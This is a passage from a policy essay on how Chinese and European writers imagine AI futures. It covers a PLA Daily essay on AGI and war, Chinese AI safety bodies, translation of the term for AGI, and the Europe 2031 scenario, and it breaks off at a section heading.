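*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) is an essay in PLA Daily, a military newspaper read mostly by serving soldiers. Rong and Hu both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng designed the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system.

Rong and Hu begin with the hope that AGI will make war rarer. If wars start because governments misjudge each other's strength, more accurate assessments from AGI should prevent some of them. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce such mistakes but see several ways it could make war more likely. Commanders might trust its predictions too much and take desperate gambles. Nobody has experience of using it in war, so it would add new uncertainty. And if AGI gives the attacker an advantage, the best defence is to strike first, which makes every crisis more dangerous.

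This last point resembles the losing superpower's last-chance attack in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, but Rong and Hu don't name an enemy country or give dates. They advise readers to prepare for an adversary's surprise attack with AGI, and they doubt that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. They want humans to keep control of weapons, and they want AI to share human values.

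Rong and Hu also give smaller countries a larger role than most American scenarios do. They argue that AGI is easier to use than nuclear weapons and spreads more easily, and that many small and medium-sized countries have already bought drones in large numbers because they are cheap. They expect something similar with AGI, and some countries may send immature weapons into battle. A small country could then cause a disaster without having a leading AI company. Rong and Hu also ask, but do not answer, whether weak nations will have any chance against an opponent with AGI.

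The essay matters for the debate about whether China is racing, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that it isn't, has acknowledged that he can't see into China's defence sector. The essay shows that Chinese officers could discuss AGI as something far more disruptive than a tool for industry, but not that the military adopted their view. Its translator found no visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing since then has been more about practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

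Scholars of international relations more often write about rules. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance") for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference. According to its subtitle, the report collects observations since China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, so it reviews a period that has already passed. Such a report can show which way diplomacy is moving without having to predict what any government will do next.

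### Chinese AI safety bodies

Some Chinese experts take catastrophic risks very seriously. In February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its leading figures include the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of it in English.

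CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua University in Beijing. When Singer and colleagues studied it, its main job was to represent China in talks abroad, and it showed few signs of testing models itself. Several of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. They check for answers that would embarrass the Chinese government and for dangers that worry foreign experts, such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

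CCID is also a member of CnAISDA, although it has little history in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry. They think the government backs CnAISDA largely because it wants a place in international discussions, while its more urgent aim at home is economic growth. Still, the people involved appear genuinely worried, and they have access to senior leaders.

Official concern goes beyond this group. Singer reports that technical experts convened by TC260, a standards committee, have studied falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on AI companions, and the risk that terrorists or amateurs could use open-weight models to make biological weapons. Any of these could easily be the opening event of a scenario, but someone would still have to write how the government responds to an attack, whether it stops companies from publishing their models, and what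 happens to the foreign users who relied on them.

In China, as elsewhere, the same institutions can promote AI and worry about it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory belongs to CnAISDA and also contributed to the Tengchong report, which describes an untroubled path to superintelligence. *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI* (Sun and Zhao, 2025) reports that Yao, who spoke at the same forum, both praised AI's potential and gave a warning.

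### A parody set in 2028

The closest thing to a dated Chinese scenario is *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis* (Chen, 2026), a humorous reply to an American scenario. In February 2026 the American firm Citrini Research published a fictional memo from June 2028, in which companies adopt AI quickly and lay off their white-collar workers. The workers then stop spending, and the damage spreads from software companies to payment firms and lenders. Share prices fell when the memo came out. Two days later Bob Chen, a Chinese venture capitalist, posted his reply on his personal WeChat blog, explaining why none of this would happen in China.

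In Chen's scenario for 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen more than 30 percent from their peak. China avoids a similar collapse because each step that led to the American one fails to happen there, each time for a slightly embarrassing reason.

| What happens in the United States | Why it doesn't happen in Chen's China |
|---|---|
| Companies replace white-collar staff with AI | Only about 4 percent of workers have white-collar jobs in competitive private firms, and state offices run on paper and face-to-face meetings |
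| AI ruins the companies that sell standard software by subscription | Chinese customers always insisted on custom-built systems, so few such companies exist |
| AI agents cut out brokers and delivery apps | Apps block each other's agents, and food delivery depends on having enough couriers |
| Agents avoid card fees by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency | Online payment fees are already low, and the government has blocked that route |
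| Private loans go bad | Households have been cutting their debts since 2022 |

Chen explains the first step by arguing that AI can use only what someone has recorded. In the government offices he describes, nobody takes minutes, and a meeting leaves behind only a sheet of paper with a few lines on it. An AI can't work out from that sheet who persuaded whom. In 2027 the big internet companies try to agree on sharing data, but they fall out at a dinner later known as the "Wuzhen breakup dinner".

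Chen's scenario makes fun of China as well as America. In it, China survives AI because it failed to modernise its offices. White-collar workers are safe partly because so many of them had already lost their jobs during the pandemic, and software developers are used to being pushed out at 35. One reader of the English translation called the scenario self-congratulatory, which overlooks much of this criticism.

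Chen's happy ending depends on China staying bad at adopting AI, while the government is trying to speed up adoption through its AI Plus plan. If the plan meets its targets, the paper and the tea-drinking won't protect anyone for long. The 120 million factory workers in his story are also safe only as long as robots remain poor at factory work, and Huawei and the Tengchong contributors expect robots to improve a lot by 2035.

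Chen's parody is probably weakest on trade. China depends on manufacturing, and Americans who have lost their jobs would buy fewer Chinese goods. Chen suggests instead that the shock would reach China mainly through people who own American shares, which is acceptable in a parody but would be a serious gap in a forecast.

In Chen's story, the United States sees that factories have protected China, so it tries to bring manufacturing home and uses its military advantage to secure resources around the world. Meanwhile, China uses cheap electricity to produce AI output and sells huge quantities of it to Americans at low prices. Washington accuses China of supplying "intellectual weapons", and Chinese officials reply that the United States grew powerful in much the same way, by supplying the combatants in the First World War. China wins, unlike in the usual American story, but the two countries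 are still the only actors. The countries that own the disputed resources are unnamed and make no decisions.

### *AI 2041*

A better-known work of Chinese fiction, *AI 2041* (2021), features other countries more prominently. It consists of ten short stories by the science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan, each followed by an essay on the technology by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China. The book was published in English for general readers. Its settings include Mumbai, Lagos, Sri Lanka and Qatar as well as Shanghai and San Francisco. Most of the stories are about private life. In one, an insurance company uses AI to influence what a family does.

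That makes the book a counterexample to the idea that stories about AI have to leave most countries out. It can include them partly because it doesn't try to tell a single history, as *AI 2027* does. Its ten stories don't have to fit together, so the writers never had to decide how events in Lagos might affect those in San Francisco.

In SHINE's *Tomorrow is today*, Chen Qiufan said that he and Lee now find the book's predictions too conservative and expect most of its ideas to become real by around 2030. Large language models have also replaced some of the methods the book described. *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large Models and Their Development Trends"), written a few years ago by the Chinese research institute Tsinghua AIR after ChatGPT came out, was similarly cautious and put AGI perhaps ten or even twenty years away.

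### Why there may be no Chinese *AI 2027*

Censorship is the most obvious explanation. A Chinese *AI 2027* would have to describe what Xi Jinping does when American AI pulls ahead and whether he attacks Taiwan. An honest version might also have to consider whether the Communist Party could lose power. A mainland publisher seems very unlikely to accept that. Censors have even removed posts about self-driving car crashes, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* says that outsiders can rarely tell whether the state, an editor or the writer decided to leave something out.

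But superintelligence isn't a forbidden subject. The Tengchong contributors gave a date for it, and Rong and Hu wrote in the military's newspaper that humans might lose control of AI. Chen used WeChat to make fun of state offices. Censorship therefore explains the lack of political events much better than the lack of stories about powerful AI.

Chinese-language writing from outside the mainland offers a partial test of whether mainland censorship alone explains the missing scenarios. If it did, Taiwan would be a natural place to look for them, because writers there can say what they like about Xi and Taiwan has more at stake than almost anywhere else in a story about chips. The same brief search turned up only a news item there, in which Chen Wei-ting summarised Huawei's forecasts for a financial website. In Hong Kong, Guo Yike, provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology,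 wrote a foreword to Huawei's report that describes the city as a meeting place of East and West where people can work out the ethics of AI. Neither text is a scenario, so either something besides censorship is discouraging writers or the search missed better examples.

Another explanation, that Chinese institutions plan and don't forecast, is only half true. Huawei has published dated forecasts since at least 2019, and its three paths to AGI are real alternatives. However, nobody in these works makes a choice. They describe growing computing power, cheaper robots and more efficient cities, but never a minister who hesitates or a company that breaks a promise. A habit of planning may well contribute to this, since a planner's job is to describe the result that everyone should work towards.

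A focus on application probably matters as well. Xi has told the industry to "prioritize practical application". Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told visiting programming coaches and students that the company looks three to five years ahead and leaves the distant future to scholars (*A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus*, 2025), although Huawei had published its ten-year forecast two months earlier. The focus on application also doesn't exclude an interest in AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Wuhan's AI Development*, find that leading state-funded institutes are looking for a different route to AGI, by applying AI in real surroundings in the city of Wuhan and letting it learn there.

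Outsiders may also have missed relevant Chinese writing. Rong and Hu's essay was public from January 2025 and a Chinese general wrote half of it, yet Western policy publications hardly mentioned it for more than a year. Many Chinese writers publish on WeChat, which search engines cover poorly. Chen jokes that AI agents in 2028 still can't get past WeChat's defences and have to use outdated material from the open web. Government institutes also write studies that never leave the ministries, and a frank Chinese scenario would most likely be among them.

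Of these explanations, censorship best accounts for the missing politics. The search was too limited to conclude from the other gaps that Chinese writers don't imagine AI futures in detail.

### Enthusiasm and the "last bus"

Surveys consistently find that Chinese people are more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 47-country survey involving the consultancy KPMG, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The New York Times offers several reasons. Chinese companies have built AI into everyday apps and mostly offer it for free, technology has improved many people's lives within a generation, and some parents trust the state to keep harmful products off the market. The government also discourages complaints. State media have compared taxi drivers who fear for their jobs to Luddites, and China has no independent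 unions to represent them.

An essay in Asterisk, an American magazine, suggests that much of this apparent enthusiasm is fear. In the late 1990s China closed or restructured huge numbers of state enterprises, and more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Many had also relied on their workplace for housing, health care and schools. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and neighbours often blamed those who couldn't adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the attitude that grew out of this period a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they expect no help if they miss it.

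In this account, the last bus was once English, then computer programming, and is now AI. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies for help installing the AI agent OpenClaw, despite official warnings about its security. One survey cited in the essay found that 95 percent of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49 percent expected it to replace jobs. A person could give both answers if they think AI will come whatever they do and that refusing it would make things worse.

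The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Most surveys ask whether AI is beneficial or whether people trust it, and a hopeful person and a resigned one may both answer yes. A survey could separate them by asking whether people would slow AI down if they could. Researchers could also compare regions. The layoffs were worst in the north-east, so if memories of them matter, people there should combine high acceptance with unusually high anxiety. However, Xiang thinks the attitude spread across the country long ago, which would make any regional difference harder to see.

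Scenarios about China need to account for why people there accept AI. If they like it because it has made their lives easier, the government can probably count on their support for some time. If they accept it because they see no alternative, mass layoffs could quickly turn them against it, and leaders worried about unrest might slow adoption for reasons unrelated to the United States. Leaders already seem aware of this risk, as the state news agency reported in January 2026 that the government was preparing a plan to deal with AI's effects on employment.

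## How language and translation decide what is read

Western policy publications long overlooked Rong and Hu's essay on AGI and war. A partial English translation, with errors, appeared a year after the essay, and a complete one came only later. According to the introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the person who translated the whole essay had held it back for some time, hoping to include it in a larger project. A web browser could have produced a rough English version in seconds, so the difficulty of translating Chinese explains very little of the delay.

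### Where texts get lost

For a text to reach readers in another language, somebody has to write it, somebody abroad has to find it, and somebody has to translate it. Readers then need enough context to see what kind of text it is and what the writer is arguing against, and they have to believe that the writer means it.

Machine translation has largely removed the third obstacle. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, a complete Chinese translation attributed to Google's Gemini 2.5 model was online. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* notes that it had 105 views when it was found.

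Finding texts is still hard. One blogger who wrote frankly about China's role in *AI 2027* called the country 东大, or "East Big", so a search for its usual name could easily miss his post. Foreign readers who don't know what to search for depend on other people's lists. *China x AI Reference list* (2025), an English reading list, began because earlier lists were short or out of date, but its own first update took a year and a half.

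It still takes a person who knows the field to explain a text's context. Rong and Hu deny that AGI is merely an "enabling" technology, which sounds unremarkable in English. Their translator notes that the Chinese word, 赋能, is standard vocabulary in China's digital economy policy. Rong and Hu were therefore disagreeing with how their government usually talks about AI, and a reader with only a machine translation would probably miss this.

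Better translation doesn't help much with distrust. On the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, some users suspected that *AI 2027* was written to influence American policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China. Americans can be just as suspicious of Chinese statements. In *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, a staged debate in the newsletter ChinaTalk, a sceptic quotes a Chinese vice premier who said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". His opponent understands the statement but dismisses it as diplomatic rhetoric.

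Cheap translation might eventually encourage people to write more, since a writer in Jakarta or Lima can now hope for foreign readers. But it doesn't remove censorship or provide the money for a year's work on a scenario.

### What Chinese readers learn about Western scenarios

Two studies have tracked the spread of Western writing about advanced AI into Chinese. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* covers the first few days after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. It draws on a search of news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, and analyses nine items: an article that ran on two mainstream sites, a forum thread, two videos and five blog posts.

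AI Era, a technology account on WeChat, wrote the mainstream article within a day. Its timeline runs from an expensive new AI in late 2025 to one that is consolidating power in December 2027, and it leaves out China. Somebody else uploaded 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the scenario's writers, stopping well before the part about the race with China. The most faithful retelling, which its writer had labelled science fiction, had 24 views. It covered the race, the theft of the American model and Taiwan.

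Going by the study's descriptions, five of the nine items discuss the US–China rivalry. Some cuts also changed the plot. The "East Big" blogger left out the ending in which people slow down, while one video maker described only that ending and told viewers to look up the other. Without the countries, *AI 2027* is much more like the Tengchong report.

The researchers suggest using censorship as a signal of what Chinese leaders think. The *AI 2027* website opened in China without special software, although it describes a coup and a democratic revolution there. If the leadership came to see AGI as a matter of national security, the researchers would expect more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter control of discussion at home and an official line. The lack of these signs could mean that AGI was not yet a priority. The researchers also suggest that censors may have left the posts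 alone because most had few readers, and Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people.

A later and larger study somewhat weakens the duller explanation. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, collected 61 mainland sources on four Western essays. Two of them, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, appeared in earlier sections. The other two were *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks of powerful AI, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Duff estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay had more than a million readers, yet all four essays were still freely accessible in mainland China. He concludes that the state has no coherent narrative about powerful AI.

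By the earlier study's criteria, Chinese leaders had not made AGI a security priority by May 2026, shortly before *AI 2027* predicted they would recognize its importance. The evidence is weak, though, because a government that took AGI very seriously might want its engineers to read foreign forecasts, and a million readers is a small audience in China.

Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese, found that 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essay they covered. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 60 percent for coverage of *AI 2027* and 18 percent for coverage of Amodei's essay, which calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out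 the Party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities".

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts, because the originals are available and some Chinese sources discuss the rivalry openly. He adds that their audience may be more interested in technology than in geopolitics. His sample can't show whether the cuts came from caution or from a preference for technology, but a comparison with coverage from places outside mainland censorship could. One comment under the earlier study mentions a column about *AI 2027* in Business Weekly, a Taiwanese magazine, and another asks for the same analysis of Western coverage. If American technology writers also skipped the China chapters about half the time, the 43 percent figure would be weak evidence of Chinese caution.

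Duff describes the coverage as sympathetic, but a source can be neutral because its writer wanted clicks and had no opinion. He also doesn't say how he searched or whether anyone checked his classifications. He suggests, based on other research into how Chinese regulation develops, that technology commentators may influence Chinese policymakers and AI companies. Counting articles can't confirm this.

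Neither study counts how often Chinese summaries kept Europe, India or any other region. A summary that leaves out China is unlikely to keep a one-sentence protest by European leaders, so Chinese readers probably learn even less about these regions than readers of the original do.

### Who translates Chinese writing about AI

University centres, think tanks, newsletters and volunteers all translate Chinese texts about AI into English. Official documents usually come first. DigiChina, a project now at Stanford, published a full translation of the State Council's 2017 AI plan twelve days after the plan came out (*China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, 2017). Its four translators disagreed about what the plan meant. According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one interpretation was that the plan was a legacy of central planning, and another was that it was a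 bureaucratic manoeuvre. Wei Dai, commenting on fortyeridania's forum post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), reported errors in a translation of the plan and retranslated part of it.

Xi's speech on AI at the Politburo session of 25 April 2025 received attention in English much sooner than Rong and Hu's essay did. By 28 April, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had translated the report by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). CSIS covered the session in its series of Chinese texts for English readers, and Geopolitechs published another translation in a newsletter, *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. DigiChina asked a panel of specialists to interpret the speech in *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*.

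This comparison covers only two texts, and Xi's words matter more than an essay by two military academics. No one seems to have published a count of translated Chinese writing on AI by type. A researcher would need both that count and the number of texts of each type that Chinese writers produce to show that policy documents crowd out essays and scenarios.

Translators have reason to prefer policy documents, because many of their readers work in government or business and need to know what Chinese officials will do next. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, covers all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, as well as several official reports, ministers' press conferences and delegates' proposals. Scenarios have no such obvious readership, so their translators have to guess whether anyone will want to read them.

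Other kinds of Chinese writing do reach English readers. CSET took 17 days to translate *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), a news article about the AI scientist Zhu Songchun. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a hobbyists' website with more than two million visitors, and Chen's parody about 2028 is also available in English. Some of this work is slow. *Topology of "China AI"*, a newsletter piece based on conversations about Chinese AI, says that AI transcription is insufficient and that preserving the speakers' ways of thinking takes hours of editing and research.

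Readers who saw only plans would miss the argument in the article about Zhu. He argues that Americans promote a story in which data, computing power and chips are barriers no other country can overcome. In his account, people elsewhere then lose confidence and invest less while capital flows to the United States, which widens the gap. The belief that other countries don't matter could therefore help make it true. Zhu offers no measurements, and confidence alone won't produce advanced chips, but what a government has read about its chances may well influence its decision on whether to build a data centre.

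### One phrase, several translations

The 15th Five-Year Plan's line about general AI is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which means "explore the development path (or paths) of 通用人工智能". That last term is literally "general artificial intelligence" and can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. English readers have had several versions of the line. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post from March 2026, uses "AGI" in its title and another term in its text. The Austrian economic chamber hosts a full translation of the plan by Euclera.

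| Where | English wording |
|---|---|
| Forum post, title | "AGI development" |
| Forum post, text | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| Euclera | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| Concordia AI's newsletter | "exploring pathways towards AGI development" |
| With CSET's usual term | explore development paths for general-purpose AI |

If the Chinese phrase means AGI, the government has told its officials to seek a way to build something like a human mind, and people who believe in a US–China race have new evidence. If it means general-purpose AI, the government wants better versions of software that can do many tasks, which fits AI Plus. The Chinese phrase has no preposition to match "towards", which suggests a goal that China hasn't reached, and no equivalent of Euclera's "actively".

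CSET's specialists disagree about how to translate the Chinese term. In a note to the article about Zhu, the translators choose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human thought. But William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who also work at CSET, told The Diplomat that the Chinese term and "AGI" are interchangeable. Many of the thousands of Chinese documents their team has studied put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. They also said that a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised "AGI", proposed the Chinese term for the same idea.

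A word's origin doesn't determine what officials mean by it years later. When the Politburo used the term in April 2023, the South China Morning Post translated it as "artificial general intelligence". ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that an article in the Communist Party's newspaper later explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. However, Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* quotes in a footnote another state newspaper's definition, which includes autonomy and creativity and so sounds more ambitious than a program with many uses.

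The choice of translation has already affected arguments about the race. Rong and Hu's translator objects that the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) relied heavily on this term and that much of its evidence suits "general-purpose AI" better. Kyle Chan, in his newsletter High Capacity, also prefers the more modest meaning for most official texts.

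Context sometimes shows which meaning a writer intends. Rong and Hu write the Chinese term once and then use the Latin letters "AGI", which their translator takes as a sign that they mean the transformative kind. The newspaper's introduction to their essay is better evidence, because it describes AGI as equal to human intelligence. The letters alone are weak evidence, since on the hobbyists' website, according to ChinaTalk, "AGI" stands mainly for the glamour of Western technology and a chance to make money quickly.

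The Five-Year Plan doesn't define the phrase. Its next sentence, in Euclera's translation, is about "general-purpose" language models, whose usual Chinese name begins with the same word, 通用. This slightly favours the modest meaning, but the phrase is too vague to support either side of the argument about a race. "General AI" is probably the best translation because it leaves the question open. A machine translation normally gives one version without mentioning the alternatives. The forum post's writer learned of the alternatives only because a commenter objected, and replied that this "certainly changes things".

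### Why so much of the world writes in English

Chinese texts often reach other non-English-speaking countries in English translation. A Spanish public innovation agency hosts an English translation of China's State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), and the Austrian chamber's copy of the newer plan is also in English. Some publishers offer more languages. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) has a menu of 20, including Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

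A translator who works from an English version of a Chinese text inherits the first translator's choice of terms. Spanish separates *inteligencia artificial general* (AGI) from *IA de uso general*, the term in European law for general-purpose AI. French has *intelligence artificielle générale* and *IA à usage général*, and Portuguese has a similar pair. If the English text says "AGI", translators into all three languages will use the first term, and their readers won't know that the Chinese was ambiguous. A Japanese translator who works directly from the Chinese can keep more of the ambiguity, because the usual Japanese term for AGI, 汎用人工知能, begins with a word that also means "general-purpose".

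Writers outside the English-speaking world therefore have good reasons to use English from the start. They control the wording, and they can reach the American companies and officials whose decisions they want to change. In Europe, English also lets Estonian and Portuguese officials read the same text, which helps explain why *Europe 2031* is in English. A scenario in English can also reach people in both China and the United States without a translator. All nine Chinese items on *AI 2027* appeared to draw directly on the English original, but few American policy analysts can read an essay in Chinese.

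The disadvantage is that writers may adopt their foreign readers' interests along with the language. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* criticizes online forums on AI safety in China for consisting mostly of expatriates and people abroad, who post in English and repeat Western ideas. This is one person's impression, but the same could easily happen elsewhere. A Brazilian who writes a scenario in English might find readers in San Francisco but none in the Brazilian ministries that would have to act on it.

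## Europe as regulator, bystander or contender

*Europe 2031*, released in June 2026, is the fullest scenario so far with Europe at its centre. Within about two weeks it was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles, as Schaefer reported in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (2026). In the scenario, Europe loses nearly all influence over AI. Whether that is plausible depends on which role Europe can play and what it would need to play it.

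### What each role requires

A regulator needs a market so valuable that foreign companies would rather follow its rules than leave. A contender needs its own frontier models and the compute to train and run them. A dependent client uses foreign AI that it can't replace, so the supplier or its government sets the terms. A bystander has nothing that would change the outcome.

In late 2026, Europe is both a regulator and a client of foreign AI developers. These roles conflict because the more European companies rely on a foreign model, the more they would lose if a regulator drove it off the market.

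Europe has little claim to be a contender. *Europe 2031* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5 percent, close to other estimates, and the power of its largest AI supercomputer at 83 megawatts, compared with 1,250 for the largest American one. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €200 billion AI fund, including €20 billion for four or five large data centres called Gigafactories. Most of the €200 billion was repackaged money or private investment that the Commission hoped for, and the Gigafactories will not open until 2029. France, Germany and the Commission also planned to create the world's best-funded non-profit AI research organisation by the end of March 2026, but missed the deadline.

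Private investment hasn't filled the gap. Mistral, the leading European developer, raised €1.7 billion in 2025, mostly from ASML, and later another €830 million. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, well over a hundred times Mistral's latest. SoftBank has promised $45 billion for data centres in France over five years, but the cloud company Fluidstack dropped its plan for a huge data centre near Paris. The EU's technology sovereignty package of June 2026 aims to attract €200 billion in private capital for data centres by 2036. According to the scenario, the largest American cloud companies are spending four times that in 2026 alone.

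### *Europe 2031* up to the fork

Seven researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote *Europe 2031*, mostly in their free time. On its *About* page (2026), they call it an attempt to "shake the continent into action" and name *AI 2027* as a major inspiration. They want readers to find this kind of future plausible, but they don't mean it as a prediction. Judith Dada, one of the seven, wrote on its release that Europeans talk about AI constantly but have barely begun to work out what real leverage would take.

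The story follows two invented friends: Caroline Dubois, a French trade official at the European Commission, and Christian Vogt, a German who runs an AI company in San Francisco. The events up to June 2026 are real, apart from the friends' private lives.

In the factual part, European officials keep finding reasons not to worry. In January 2025, they conclude from DeepSeek's cheap R1 model that compute hardly matters. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints that August, they decide that AI is a bubble. Meanwhile, American developers let AI write most of their code, and Commission policy does not allow the officials who regulate such tools to use them on work devices.

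In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The company gave a small group of partners, mainly American companies, early access so they could repair their systems. No company or government in the EU was among them. When Anthropic wanted to add seventy organisations, many of them European, the White House objected. An executive order in June then asked American developers to give the US government up to thirty days with their most powerful models before release, and a say in who else could use them early.

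The speculation starts in August 2026. The German chancellor returns from San Francisco convinced that Europe has misjudged AI, and he, the French president and the European Commission's president must decide what to do. Their technical advisers want to exempt data centre builders from almost all regulation. Their political advisers warn that voters, who dislike AI, would remove the leaders from office, and suggest a milder plan, which the leaders choose.

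Its main measure is a Digital Sovereignty Regulation, which requires critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. The plan is popular, but it assumes that European companies will have good enough software to sell by then. Caroline asks for a fallback in a memo, but the plan does not change.

### From the fork to March 2031

In mid-2027 a Chinese company publishes a model that can hack as well as Mythos. Criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their systems. The public bodies that switched early to European suppliers suffer most because their defences are worse. The United States and China then restrict open frontier models. The attacks ease, but Europe has lost its main substitute for American AI.

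Helios, the story's fictional European champion, manages to stay about eighteen months behind the American frontier until early 2028, but as AI progress speeds up, that lag comes to equal several generations of models.

In May 2028 the world is short of AI chips because ASML can build only 85 of its most advanced machines a year. The US government demands that ASML also stop selling and servicing the older machines that China uses for ordinary chips. The European Commission supports the Dutch government, but other EU members fear American retaliation, and Japan and South Korea decline to help. The US then threatens to apply its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and the Dutch give in without getting anything in return.

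This is probably the most debatable step in the story. Everyone is waiting for ASML's machines, so sanctions on the company would hurt American AI developers too. The story includes this objection, but its Dutch government decides it can't risk assuming the threat is a bluff. That may be right, but it is a judgement about Europe's willingness to resist pressure and has little to do with AI.

By April 2029 compute is so scarce that the United States rations it. Close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, keep unrestricted commercial access, while rivals such as China get none. Most of Europe is in a middle group of about 100 countries, which together may receive no more than 25 percent of any American provider's capacity for running frontier models. European customers had been using nearly that much by themselves, so their allocation falls by about half.

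In the story, the Commission wants to retaliate under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law against economic pressure from foreign governments. The proposal fails to win a qualified majority because the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the Baltic states oppose it and Italy abstains. A qualified majority normally requires 15 of the 27 member countries, with 65 percent of the EU's population. These seven countries have only about 28 percent, so the other twenty could have passed the measure without them. For the vote to fail, another large country such as Spain, or several smaller ones, would also have to oppose it or abstain. The error is small, but it comes where the plot most depends on Europe being unable to act together.

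Europe then declines quickly. European companies pay for both AI and the employees it has made redundant, because labour law makes dismissals hard. American firms with better AI take their customers. In 2030 Atlas, the story's leading American AI company, moves to buy Germany's largest carmaker, which is nearly bankrupt, to build robots in its factories. The German government blocks the sale, then allows it after the White House imposes tariffs on European cars. Tax revenue falls as welfare costs rise. Chinese state funds lend to a Portuguese bank, the Greek government and a Spanish region, and nobody is sure what they want in exchange, though some analysts suspect it is ASML.

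In March 2031 the United States proposes making ASML part of a joint Dutch-American company in which the US government would control output, customers and technology transfer. In return, the United States would invest in the company to build new production sites in America, and would pay every European citizen a yearly sum, starting at perhaps €100. For about 450 million people, that is €45 billion in the first year. If Europe refuses, it loses all access to American AI. China responds by threatening to restrict rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign.

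Europe has three options:

- It can accept the American terms and become a protectorate in all but name.
- It can side with China, which might rescue southern Europe's finances, and face American punishment.
- It can refuse both, and risk losing frontier AI and essential industrial supplies together.

Six European leaders meet American officials in Washington to decide. An AI that has spied on all six leaders is advising the Americans. The main story ends before the leaders choose, though Schaefer describes the ending as a European surrender. An epilogue set in 2034 suggests that things went badly.

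### A European story with two deciding powers

*Europe 2031* responds to the complaint that AI scenarios leave out Europe, but it still assumes that only the United States and China decide what happens. Europe has the least control over events even though it gets the most pages. If European leaders did nothing between 2026 and 2031, the Americans would still lead in AI software and the Chinese in robots, and the two would still be close to war over Taiwan. For most of the story, Europe is a client, and the Netherlands is the site of a factory that others want.

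The exception is the final meeting. Access to ASML's best machines could let China catch up, so Europe might change who wins if it sided with China, but the scenario ends just before Europe could act.

They do think Europe could have done better. In the epilogue, Caroline says that it could have raised its share of the world's compute from 5 percent to 15 or perhaps 20 percent in five years by cutting permit times from two years to three months and working with American companies. She says the threat of losing that much compute would then have restrained Washington. She also says that global capacity was nearly doubling every year. If it doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, and Europe's would have to grow 96-fold just to reach 15 percent. European capacity would have to multiply by about two and a half every year, although data centres take years to build.

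Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) recommends this build-out, along with a coalition of middle powers, labour laws that protect workers' incomes more than their current jobs, and investment in robotics and industrial AI. It also recommends a positive account of what AI could do for people but doesn't provide one.

### The Fable block

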